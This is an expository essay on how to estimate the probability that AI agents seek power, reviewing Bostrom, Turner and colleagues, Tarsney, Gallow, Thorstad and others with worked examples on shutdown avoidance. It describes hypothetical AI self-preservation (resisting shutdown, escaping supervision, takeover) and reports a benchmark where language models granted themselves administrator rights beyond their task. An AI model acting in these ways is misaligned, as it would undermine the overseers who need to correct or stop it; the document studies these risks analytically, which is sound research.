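# The assumptions needed to put a probability on AI agents seeking power

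## What a probability of power-seeking depends on

In the literature on AI safety, power-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system gains or keeps the ability to influence what happens in the world. Examples include gathering money or computing capacity, escaping human supervision and resisting shutdown. The worry is mainly about AI agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes these roughly as systems that have goals in the external world, hold beliefs about it, and act in whatever way they believe will best achieve those goals. A familiar argument is that power is useful for most possible goals, so most agents would seek it, and that a sufficiently capable agent seeking power over humanity could cause a catastrophe.

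To say how likely an AI agent is to seek power, we would have to know what it wants, or at least how probable each of its possible goals is. We would also have to know which choices it will face, and what an agent with those goals would do when facing them.

### Goals, utilities, rewards and priors

The vocabulary comes from decision theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. An example about an office promotion can introduce most of the terms. Maria has just joined a firm and could apply to run her department.

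Maria's final goal is whatever she values for its own sake, which might be finishing a novel or raising her children well. Running the department is at best an instrumental goal, a means to something else. A utility function expresses her final goals by assigning a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes she prefers. Suppose getting the post is worth 1 to her, applying and failing is worth 0 because it would damage her relationship with her boss, and never applying is worth 0.6. Applying is a lottery, which in this literature means any probability distribution over outcomes. If her chance of success is 70%, the expected utility of applying is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. An expected utility maximiser takes the option with the highest expected utility, so Maria applies. If her chance were 50%, she would not apply. Her policy, the rule that determines what she does in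 each situation, is to apply whenever her chance of success is above 60%.

A stranger who does not know about the 0.6 can still hold a prior over goals, which is a probability distribution over Maria's possible final goals, set before anyone has observed her behaviour. Suppose the stranger knows how she ranks success and failure, and thinks the value she places on staying put is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Then the stranger's probability that she applies equals her chance of success. If that chance is 70%, she applies whenever she values staying put at less than 0.7, and seven-tenths of the possible values are below 0.7. This is a complete, if tiny, calculation of a probability of power-seeking, and its result depends on the prior.

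*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses reinforcement learning and models an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action moves the agent from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state, which the agent collects whenever it visits that state. With a reward function, Maria would collect something for each day she spent as head of department, whereas a utility function scores the whole story by its outcome. The discount rate, a factor between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. At a discount rate of 0.5, a reward three steps away keeps an eighth of its value; at 0.99, it keeps 97%. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects a larger discounted total.

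Both set-ups assume an agent that is good at getting what it wants. Tarsney concedes that expected utility maximisation is a substantive assumption, though it concerns how the agent reasons from ends to means, not what its ends are. Some writers defend the assumption by arguing that any other kind of agent would be open to sure losses, which optimisation would eliminate. Tarsney is sceptical of that defence.

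### Bostrom's two theses

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states the two claims on which most later arguments rest. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An agent could have a great deal of it and care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom adds some caveats, such as that a system with very little intelligence might lack the memory for complicated motives. He also says that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, which may differ from what is easy to build.

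The orthogonality thesis allows for an enormous range of possible goals, but it does not establish how likely an actual agent is to have any of them. One might well think that an AI system trained for a particular task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want any of the other things it could want. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* calls this a fair concern but sets it aside for the sake of argument.

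Bostrom's second claim is the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that certain means would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The means he lists are self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. For example, an agent that wants digits of pi can calculate more of them if it stays switched on and has more computers. Tarsney observes that many if not all of the items on such lists are forms of power or ways of getting it, which is why later writers tend to speak of power-seeking.

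The second thesis matters for prediction because it is meant to work without knowledge of the agent's goal. Bostrom describes three ways to forecast what a superintelligent agent will do. If its designers can reliably give it a goal, one can predict that it will pursue that goal. If somebody creates it by copying a human mind, it may inherit human motives. The third way, which relies on convergent instrumental reasons, is for a forecaster who has neither kind of information and knows next to nothing about the agent's final values. To put a probability on power-seeking, even this forecaster has to say how probability is distributed over the agent's possible goals.

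### Useful and pursued

In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers what an agent is likely to do from what would help it. Gallow denies that this inference holds. Being a billionaire might well help him to pursue his ends, he writes, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take to secure it, and he might fail anyway. An AI system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to enhance its own cognition or hoard resources first, because that would only delay the delivery.

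Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also distinguishes between power being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He then distinguishes between pursuing some power and pursuing a lot of it. Most people want to be paid, few rob banks, and fewer still try to take over the world. Arguments for catastrophe depend on the strongest claim, that a wide range of agents would probably pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

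Gallow's billionaire and Thorstad's bank robber illustrate different gaps. Gallow's example concerns what the agent gives up by trying and the risk of failing, which depend on the situation as well as on what the agent cares about. Thorstad's concerns an agent that cares about more than one thing. The utility function of an expected utility maximiser already includes any scruple about robbery, because it assigns low utility to every outcome in which the agent has robbed a bank. So his example bears on which utility functions agents are likely to have, and a prior that gave no weight to scruples would leave this out. Bostrom notes that agents without cheap technology, or with rivals of similar strength, may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources. But he says this in his commentary, and the word "likely" in his thesis does not account for it.

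### The probability as a sum

The rules of probability show where each of these considerations belongs. For an agent with a given training history,

P(power-seeking) = Σ P(situation) × P(goal given training and situation) × P(power-seeking act given goal and situation)

where the sum runs over every situation the agent might face and every goal it might have.

P(situation) is the probability that the agent faces a particular decision, defined by which options it has, what each would probably lead to, and who might stop it. Gallow says he knows a very natural way to spread probabilities over an agent's desires but not over all the decisions it could face, so he stipulates decisions one at a time. Many formal results also stipulate the decision, so they don't give a value for P(situation).

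P(goal given training and situation) is the prior over goals after accounting for how the agent came to be. Krakovna and Kramar of DeepMind point out in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) that training shapes the goal towards what the developers prefer rather than picking one at random from all possible rewards, though the agent may still end up with a goal that differs from the reward it was trained on. The probability is also conditioned on the situation because the situation can carry information about the goal. For example, a company that puts an agent in charge of its servers has probably chosen one that it trained for such work.

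For an ideal agent, the factor P(power-seeking act given goal and situation) is 1 if seeking power is the single best option for its goal and 0 if another option is better. Turner and colleagues work in this ideal setting. They ask for the probability that an action is optimal when the reward function comes from a given distribution, and they leave it to later work to extend the theory from optimal policies to the learned policies of real systems. A real system may overlook a route to power or reason badly about one, and then the factor lies between 0 and 1.

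Suppose that when a post comes up, Maria has a 90% chance of getting it half the time and a 10% chance the other half. With the stranger's even-handed prior, the probability that she applies is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A forecaster who looked only at the posts she was likely to get would have said 90%.

### What counts as power

Calculating the probability of power-seeking requires specifying which acts count as seeking power, and definitions differ considerably. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure a state's power by the reward an optimal agent could expect to collect from that state onward, averaged over a distribution of reward functions and adjusted to exclude the reward for the starting state itself. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power. These measurements depend on the chosen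 distribution. If it includes only reward functions that reward the shutdown state, that state has the most power. The prior over goals can therefore enter the calculation twice, in the assumptions about what agents want and in the definition of power.

Tarsney avoids that dependence by comparing the sets of lotteries an agent can bring about. A wider range means more power, whatever the agent wants. Gallow warns against a definition that makes the question trivial. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and at no cost, then it is obviously useful, just as free birthday candles are. Thorstad adds that an agent can seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense in order to benefit humanity or save the whales, so a high probability of that kind of power-seeking is not necessarily alarming.

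Experimenters need a definition they can apply to behaviour. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven leading language models administer a Linux computer in an isolated test environment. They counted attempts to gain resources, evade oversight or avoid termination as power-seeking only when these went beyond what the task required. By this definition, a model that must create a user account with read-only access to some log files seeks power if it also grants itself unrestricted administrator rights, but not if it raises its privileges only as the task requires. Across 2,800 tasks, and after a correction for the bias of the automated judges, the models' estimated rates ranged from 0 to about 5%. Turner and colleagues' definition could also count the necessary privileges, which would give a higher rate for the same behaviour. The benchmark also keeps the kind of situation nearly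 constant and averages over whatever goals the models have, so its percentages estimate only part of the sum.

### The missing distribution

Tarsney acknowledges at the end of his paper that, except in one extreme case, he has not said how much more likely an agent is to choose more power over less. In general, nobody can say without precise assumptions about the distribution from which the agent's utility function is drawn. These assumptions can be simple. For example, if the utility of each outcome is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 (so that utilities are independent and identically distributed, or IID), one can calculate the probability of any choice in any given situation. But Tarsney finds no good reason to adopt that distribution or any other. He says we also lack well-motivated assumptions about the costs and risks an agent would have to bear in seeking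 power over humanity.

Tarsney says that in one sense exact figures don't matter, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would show power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about. He would most like to have a calculation for an agent that has only a limited chance of success and would lose a lot if it failed, such as one that moves against humanity while people can still detect and stop it.

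Maria's promotion shows when the choice of prior matters most. Suppose two more strangers predict whether she will apply. One expects colleagues to be contented and uses a prior whose density rises in proportion to the value of staying put. The other expects them to be restless and uses the mirror image of that prior. When Maria's chance of success is 90%, the contented prior gives an 81% probability that she applies and the restless prior gives 99%, so both strangers expect her to apply. When her chance is 10%, the probabilities are 1% and 19%. Quite different priors therefore lead to similar forecasts when power takes little to get and the attempt is nearly certain to succeed, but the forecast depends mostly on the prior when the attempt is unlikely to succeed and the agent would lose a lot by failing.

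There are five views on what one may assume about the distribution of an agent's goals. Turner and colleagues hold that establishing a tendency to seek power requires no particular prior, because in environments with certain symmetries, most ways of reshuffling a reward function's values over the states favour keeping options open. Tarsney holds that someone ignorant of an agent's goals can still rank some of its options by how likely the agent is to choose them, but his approach leaves other options unranked and gives no number except in an extreme case. Gallow uses an explicit probability distribution over desires and finds only weak biases, towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's desires and having more choices later. Krakovna and Kramar take the distribution from training and argue that, under some simplifying assumptions, most of the goals consistent with an agent's training would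 lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad thinks it is a mistake to count reshufflings at all, because facts about how an agent would behave with its values reshuffled are "motivationally inert" and reveal little about what it will do with the values it has.

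## The view that symmetry is enough to show a tendency

Any prior over an AI agent's goals can be criticised as made up. The most ambitious reply is that a forecaster doesn't need one. Turner and colleagues prove statements of roughly this form: if you take any goal and reshuffle its values over the states of the environment in every possible way, at least half of the resulting goals will favour keeping options open. This applies to goals that nobody has thought of, as well as the one a designer actually wrote down. The theorem doesn't assume a prior, so someone who expects agents to accept shutdown can't dismiss it by saying that the forecaster chose an alarming one, and has to explain why the agent's goal should come from the minority.

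This is a strong position, and most of the dispute about it has not concerned the proofs. How much it implies about the probability of power-seeking depends on what "most" means. This is easiest to see in the small environment that Turner and colleagues use as their case study.

### A shutdown state and two rooms

The environment has eight states. From the start, the agent can step into a left hall, a right hall or a shutdown state, which it can never leave. Each hall opens onto a room with an upper and a lower state. In the right room, the agent can stay in either state or move between them. In the left room, it can stay only in the lower state, because the upper one always leads straight back to the lower one. The agent cannot return to the start or cross from one room to the other, and nothing happens by chance.

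Turner and colleagues describe what an agent can do in such an environment using visit distributions, which record how much time a policy spends in each state, with later steps discounted. At a discount rate of 0.5, an agent in the shutdown state spends 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 units of time there and none anywhere else. An agent that starts in the lower left state and keeps moving up and down spends 4/3 units in the lower state and 2/3 in the upper one. A policy's value under a reward function is the time it spends in each state multiplied by that state's reward, summed over all states.

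Visit distributions separate what the agent can do from what it wants, because one can list those available from a state without specifying a reward. Shutdown has one. The lower left state has two, since the agent can stay or alternate. The lower right state has three, since the agent can stay, alternate, or move up and stay there. The agent never needs to alternate in the right room, though, because settling in whichever of the two states has the higher reward is always at least as good.

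### How much power each state gives

Turner and colleagues write POWER in capitals for their technical measure of it. For a state s and a discount rate γ,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn from the prior, R(s) is the reward for s, and V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total reward an agent starting in s could collect under R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot control that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted total into an average per step, and E averages over the prior.

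Suppose the reward for each state is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An agent in shutdown collects the same reward forever, and a single draw averages 1/2, so shutdown has a POWER of 1/2. An agent in the lower right state can settle on the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3, so that state has a POWER of 2/3. An agent in the lower left state can take the better of two rewards on the first step, but it always returns to the lower left state on the second. Its expected rewards are 2/3, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, which gives a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

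| State | POWER | At γ = 0.5 | As γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lower left | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Lower right | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Turner had a practical reason to be interested in measuring power by averaging over goals. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described an earlier method of his that penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve randomly generated goals. He hoped that an agent that preserved those abilities would also, more or less by accident, preserve its ability to do what its designers really wanted. The method worked in his experiments, but he couldn't say why, beyond the intuition that an agent's ability to do one thing often goes with its ability to do another. He wrote the paper on power to find out what about the structure of the world makes these abilities go together.

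The ranking in the table looks right, but it depends on the uniform prior, and a different prior could put any of the three states on top. To make sense without a choice of prior, the claim that the right room gives more power has to mean something other than a comparison of averages.

### Counting the reshuffled goals

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions produced by assigning its eight numbers to the eight states in any order. The orbit has 8! = 40,320 members if the numbers all differ, but only eight if the function assigns 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest.

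The proof finds a copy of the smaller set of options inside the larger one. It swaps each state on the left with its counterpart on the right, matching hall with hall, upper with upper and lower with lower. This turns every route through the left room into one the agent could take through the right room. If a reward function makes going left strictly better than going right, the proof applies the same swap to its rewards. The rewards that made going left better now lie in the right room, where the agent can collect them by the corresponding route. The left room now offers at most what the right room offered before, so going right is strictly better. Because the swap sends different reward functions to different reward functions, an orbit never contains more reward functions that favor left than favor right.

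The swap doesn't always turn a goal that sends the agent right into one that sends it left. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 in the upper right state, 0.8 in the lower left and 0 elsewhere, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. The agent goes right and gets 1 per step. After the swap, the 1 is in the upper left state, where the agent can get it only every other step, and the 0.8 is in the lower right state, where the agent can stay. The agent still goes right. Because of goals like this one, more goals send the agent to the right room than to the left.

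Turner and colleagues compare the procedure to a vote among the members of the orbit. A majority for the right room means that at least as many members strictly prefer it as strictly prefer the left, so at least half of the orbit finds right at least as good. They prove this for which action is optimal, and prove a matching result for which state has more POWER. The members of an orbit can also be whole priors, each obtained from one prior by reshuffling the states. In that case, the theorem implies that at least as many of the reshuffled priors make right more likely to be optimal than left as make left more likely than right.

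These results hold at every discount rate, but they require the routes to match step for step, and Turner and colleagues call the symmetries "hard-to-satisfy". To get a broader result, they assume that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, as a very patient agent would. The average depends only on where the agent can spend forever, so the routes there no longer need to match. If one part of the environment contains a copy of all the long-run options in another part, and the options don't overlap, most goals favour ending up in the larger part. An agent that has shut down can't do anything else, so shutdown meets the condition about overlap almost by definition. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that average-reward maximisers will tend to avoid shutdown.

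### Agents that fall short of the optimum

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the tendency does not require an optimal agent, which no real system is. The paper replaces the optimal agent with any procedure that takes a setting, such as a utility function, and returns the probability of choosing each of two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every setting that makes A more likely into one that makes B more likely. If n different permutations do this and never produce the same setting twice, then B is at least as likely as A for at least n/(n + 1) of the settings in every orbit.

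Their example is the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three possible endings. The player can die at once by running into a ghost, or get past it and finish with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death has the highest utility in two of them, so an agent that maximises utility dies in those two and survives in the other four. The table shows what other decision procedures do with the same six assignments.

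| How the player chooses | Survival likelier | Equally likely | Death likelier | Average chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Chance rises exponentially with utility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| At random among endings worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| At random among all endings | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Always death | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

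Only the last procedure isn't retargetable. The others all count as tending to survive, including the player who wants the worst outcome and the one who doesn't care. This makes the result very robust, but it also means that little of the tendency comes from the agent being clever. Averaged over the six arrangements, a perfect maximiser dies exactly as often as a player who picks an ending at random, because two of the three endings lie beyond the ghost and reshuffling removes every other difference between the endings.

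Competence still matters in another way, because an agent has to be able to reach an outcome before anyone can redirect it there. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. Suppose the reward adds a fixed number of points for each key, sword, torch and amulet the player holds at the end. Of these items, only a key is available in the first room. A player able to explore the whole level would leave that room under at least three-quarters of the ways to reshuffle positive values among the four items. But DQN, a 2015 learning algorithm, never reached the first key. Changing what the items are worth can't change its behaviour, so it isn't retargetable away from the first room. Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that explores far better, is probably retargetable in this way.

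Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since a method that can train a system for only one task isn't much use. They expect that once such methods are good enough, most settings of the reward will produce agents that seek power in the real world. They acknowledge that part of this is speculation. They also list cases in which their results are no cause for worry, including an agent whose goals are aligned with human interests and one whose decisions are retargetable only over its immediate actions, not over outcomes.

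### From a count to a probability

The theorem about n permutations also gives a better bound for the environment with two rooms. A goal favours shutdown if shutdown gives more reward per step than anything else the agent could do forever. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of the lower left, upper right or lower right state makes staying in that state better than shutdown. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has three partners that favour staying on. No two such goals share a partner, because the new position of the high reward shows which swap produced it. So for at least three-quarters of every orbit, a patient agent does at least as well by avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues had proved this only for at least half of every orbit.

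The words "at least as well" matter because the count includes indifferent goals. In the orbit of a goal that gives a reward of 1 in a single state, one of the eight members favours shutdown and four each favour a room. The other three put the reward in the start or a hall, which the agent can visit only once, so that reward doesn't affect its long-run average. The bound counts these three on the side of avoiding shutdown.

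Turning these proportions into a probability requires an assumption about how likely each member of an orbit is. The obvious choice is a symmetric prior, which gives a goal and all its permutations the same probability. For at least three-quarters of the goals in each orbit, avoiding shutdown is at least as good as being shut down, so a goal drawn from a symmetric prior has at least a 75% probability of being one of them.

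The exact probabilities can be calculated for independent uniform rewards, which are one example of a symmetric prior. Let x be the reward for shutdown. The chance that both states in the right room have rewards below x is x². The left room is worse than shutdown if the lower state's reward and the average reward of the two states are both below x. The chance of this is 3x²/2 if x is at most 1/2, and 2x − 1/2 − x²/2 if x is higher. Multiplying the two chances and averaging over all values of x gives 113/480, so shutdown is best with a probability of about 23.5%. The same method gives 29.4% for the left room and 47.1% for the right room, so the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of about 76.5%.

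The figure is close to the bound because the agent can stay forever in any of four states, and if those were its only options, each would be best a quarter of the time. The agent can also alternate in the left room, so shutdown is best slightly less than a quarter of the time.

Suppose that the designers want the agent to shut down when it has the chance, and that they succeed with probability q. If they succeed, the agent's reward is 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else. If they fail, its rewards are independent uniform draws, as before. The probability that the agent avoids shutdown is then (1 − q) × 76.5%. At q = 0.5 this is 38%, and at q = 0.9 it is below 8%. If q is above about 0.35, the agent is more likely to choose shutdown than to avoid it.

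This prior doesn't contradict any theorem. Its orbit has eight members, each of which puts the weight q on rewarding a different state. Under seven of them, avoiding shutdown is more likely to be optimal than shutdown, as Turner and colleagues proved. The eighth is the designers' prior. A forecaster who has reason to hold the designers' prior learns nothing about the agent from the results under the other seven. The theorem alone is therefore compatible with any probability from 0 to 1, even in an environment that satisfies all its conditions.

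Turner and colleagues largely grant this. They write that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under their conditions, but that we do have prior information because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. In a footnote, they concede that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others. But they argue that it may still be hard to specify a goal that doesn't reward the bad kind of power-seeking.

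The probability that an agent avoids shutdown depends on how strongly its design and training favour some goals over others. Suppose the agent has three alternatives to shutdown, and exactly a quarter of the goals in an orbit favour shutdown. If design and training make each of those goals w times as likely as each of the others, the probability of avoiding shutdown is 3/(3 + w), which is 50% at w = 3. With n alternatives, it is n/(n + w), so the bias needed grows with the number of alternatives. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it best for Pac-Man to die immediately. If so, a designer who wanted an agent to accept that would need to make each of those reward functions about a million times as likely as each of the others.

 

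A millionfold bias may be easier to reach than it sounds, because most members of an orbit are goals that nobody would write down. Turner and Tadepalli observe that a typical reward function would look like random noise to a human, whereas the ones people use tend to have a compact structure. Designers who never consider the noisy functions already depart from the symmetric prior by an enormous factor, though not necessarily toward shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar argue, under simplifying assumptions, that trained agents would still tend to avoid shutdown. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, questions how far such theorems bear on the risk from AI.

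### Where the theorems apply

The conditions of the theorems exclude more environments than the informal summaries suggest. The theorems allow for chance in principle, but they require one option to contain an exact copy of the other, and chance tends to prevent this. In Maria's application for promotion, for example, no reshuffling of outcomes turns the certainty of staying put into a 70–30 gamble between getting the post and failing, so neither option contains a copy of the other. Reshuffling her values of 1, 0 and 0.6 over the three outcomes anyway gives six arrangements, and exactly three of them favour applying.

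The same happens in Pac-Man if a ghost moves at random and the final screen records where it was. Running into a ghost leads to one particular ending for certain, while a player who survives can't be sure which ending will follow. A little noise would hardly change a figure such as 76.5%, even though it removes the exact copies that the proof requires. A lot of noise would change the figure considerably. If avoiding shutdown always leads to a random mix of very many states, the average reward under the uniform prior will be close to 1/2 whatever the agent does, and shutdown will have a higher reward about half the time.

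Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to satisfy, and they hope later results will cover options that are almost copies. They also limit their claims to finite environments that the agent can observe completely.

Cycles and reversible actions cause a different problem, because they can make an agent more likely to choose the action with less POWER. For example, a car on a one-way street has five places to stop, the last of which amounts to shutdown. At each place the car can wait or drive on. Waiting keeps more options open, so it has more POWER for a patient agent. But if rewards are independent and identically distributed, the first place is the best of the five only 20% of the time, so the car drives on with a probability of 80%. That probability is 75% at the second place and 67% at the third.

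Turner replied to this example that most such agents still end up somewhere other than the last place, which is true, since only a fifth of them reach it. The theorem about long-run options doesn't apply to the choice between waiting and driving on, because a car that waits can still drive on later, so the two sets of options overlap. It applies to forks, where each choice rules out what the other would have allowed. Turner has said that he can nearly always use the theorems to reason about a new environment, apart from problems he had already flagged, such as partial observability. He agreed with his critics that the paper needed a clearer account of when the theorems apply.

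An agent that can undo its actions may have little power to gain from them. Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount rate. If γ is 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. An agent that could always go back for the money would therefore gain almost no POWER by taking it now.

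Even a large difference in POWER doesn't guarantee that going to the more powerful state is optimal for most goals, since getting there may take a detour. Turner explained this in a follow-up post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, after the researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy had pointed out a mistake in how he interpreted an early result. A school leaver can go to college and choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third. College remains possible after trade school, so trade school leaves all three careers open. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, the school leaver should go straight to college two times out of three. An appendix by Turner and colleagues gives a similar example in a small environment. One action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet with uniformly distributed rewards the first is optimal with a probability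 of only 1/3.

### Trained systems

In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, and thought that such an agent would very probably resist correction. His step from the theorems to that prediction assumes that the agent pursues the objective somebody specified.

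Turner himself came to doubt this assumption. Turner and Tadepalli warn in a footnote that they use "reward function" loosely when they treat it as a description of a trained agent's goals. In many training methods, the reward determines how the learning algorithm adjusts the network after each attempt. This doesn't necessarily produce a network that tries to maximise reward, especially in situations unlike those it trained on. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different rewards would still produce different goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. In that case, the training process could be retargetable even if the agent doesn't try to maximise reward.

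Turner at first defended the study of optimal policies as a simplified problem to solve before turning to realistic agents. A critic replied that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and that a simplification can mislead people about what they want to understand. Turner later wrote that the critic had been right and that he had made a serious error by not listening. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan with a utility function of their own. For such agents, though, one would have to count the goals that training can put inside a network, and the symmetries of the environment give no reason to think that training is as likely to produce one of these goals as its permutation.

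## The view that ignorance ranks some options but gives no number

If the symmetries of an environment don't show which goals training will produce, a forecaster can instead start from complete ignorance of the agent's goals, as Tarsney does. His forecaster knows only that the agent has some goals and is good at pursuing them. This is enough to rank some pairs of options but not others.

Tarsney also wants to avoid the discounted rewards of reinforcement learning. His agents can value final outcomes in any way, and his model includes chance from the start.

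### What an agent can still bring about

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, and at others chance determines it, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent would do at every choice it might reach, which can include choosing at random. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome, and the set of these lotteries is everything the agent can bring about from its current point in the tree.

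Suppose again that Maria's chance of getting the post is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. If she has to decide without knowing which, she can apply, stay put, or toss a coin to choose between them. Applying gives her a 50% chance of success. Now suppose a colleague on the hiring committee will tell her which it is if she asks. Asking gives her four strategies that don't involve a coin.

| Strategy after asking | Gets the post | Applies and fails | Stays put |
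|---|---|---|---|
| Apply whatever the answer | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Stay whatever the answer | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Apply only if the chance is 90% | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Apply only if the chance is 10% | 5% | 45% | 50% |

With three outcomes, every lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the certain outcomes. If Maria doesn't ask, her lotteries form a line segment between the first two rows of the table. If she asks, they form a parallelogram with that segment as a diagonal. Her goals determine the direction in which expected utility rises across the triangle, and she picks the available point farthest in that direction. With utilities of 1 for the post, 0 for failing and 0.6 for staying, she does best without asking if she stays, for a utility of 0.6. If she asks, she can apply if the chance is 90% and stay otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.75.

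An expected utility maximiser evaluates each branch by the best lottery it could still reach after taking that branch. Ranking options by power therefore means ranking sets of lotteries.

### Three conditions for ignorance

Tarsney models ignorance by placing three conditions on the prior over utility functions. Since there are finitely many outcomes, he can scale all utilities to lie between 0 and 1.

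The prior must be symmetric, so that every member of an orbit is equally likely. Tarsney's reason is that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no grounds for expecting it to favour one outcome over another.

The prior must also be regular, because an ignorant forecaster can't exclude any kind of goal in advance. With three outcomes, each utility function is a point in a cube with sides of length 1, and a regular prior gives positive probability to every region of the cube with positive volume.

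Finally, the prior must be almost surely non-uniform, meaning there is zero probability that the utility function gives every outcome the same value. A system with such a function has no goals in any useful sense, so Tarsney doesn't count it as an agent.

He calls an expected utility maximiser a random agent if its utility function is drawn from any prior that meets these conditions. The agent chooses at random between equally good options. It is certain that its utilities won't change, so the model can't represent an agent's interest in keeping its present goals, which is one item on Bostrom's list.

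Tarsney assumes nothing more about the prior, so a claim about random agents has to hold for every prior that meets the three conditions.

Symmetry is the condition most open to doubt, because it depends on how the forecaster lists the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster lists three outcomes for Maria: getting the post, failing and staying put. If there are no ties, symmetry gives each a one-in-three chance of being her favourite. Another forecaster divides staying put into staying in her present team and moving to a different one. With four outcomes, the chance that her favourite is some form of staying put rises to one in two, even though Maria's psychology is the same.

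### More lotteries to choose from

Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. Each describes how a random agent chooses between two options when some relation, such as "gives more power", ranks one above the other. The relation is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to take the higher-ranked option as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to take the higher-ranked option, and absolutely convergent if it always does so with probability 1.

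The simplest way for one option to give more power than another is inclusion, meaning that it leaves available every lottery the other does and at least one more. According to Proposition 1, this relation is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

No agent can strictly prefer the smaller option, because everything in it is also available in the larger one. The proof then shows that some agents strictly prefer the larger option. Because agents can randomise, the smaller option's set of lotteries has no dents or holes, so a straight line (or, with more outcomes, a flat surface) can separate it from any lottery available only in the larger option. A utility function that increases across the line towards that lottery ranks it above everything in the smaller set. Slightly changing the utilities preserves this ranking, so it holds for a whole region of utility functions, which has positive probability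 by regularity. All other agents are indifferent and toss a coin. The probability of choosing the larger option is therefore 1/2 plus half the probability that the agent strictly prefers it.

Asking the colleague is the larger option for Maria, because she can ignore the answer and have any lottery she could have had before. But someone who likes the excitement of applying so much that even failing beats staying put would gain nothing from asking, because they would apply whatever the answer. Tarsney gives no probabilities for cases like this, but they are easy to calculate for a given prior. If the three utilities are independent and uniform, the answer would affect the decision of about 27% of agents, so about 63% would ask.

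That majority depends on how the agent breaks ties. If asking has any disadvantage, however small, the 73% of agents who gain nothing from it won't ask, and the probability falls from 63% to 27% or less. Tarsney's result still supports an asymmetry, because some agents would give something up to have the larger set of lotteries and none would do so to have the smaller one.

Strict convergence also doesn't guarantee any particular margin. Suppose there are a hundred outcomes, and the prior puts nearly all its weight on agents that value exactly one of them. One option leads to a particular outcome, and the other lets the agent choose between that outcome and one more. Only agents that value the added outcome strictly prefer the second option, so if indifferent agents choose at random, a random agent takes it about 50.5% of the time. If the prior rules out agents that value two outcomes equally,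 the figure is 75%, the highest any symmetric prior can give for this choice.

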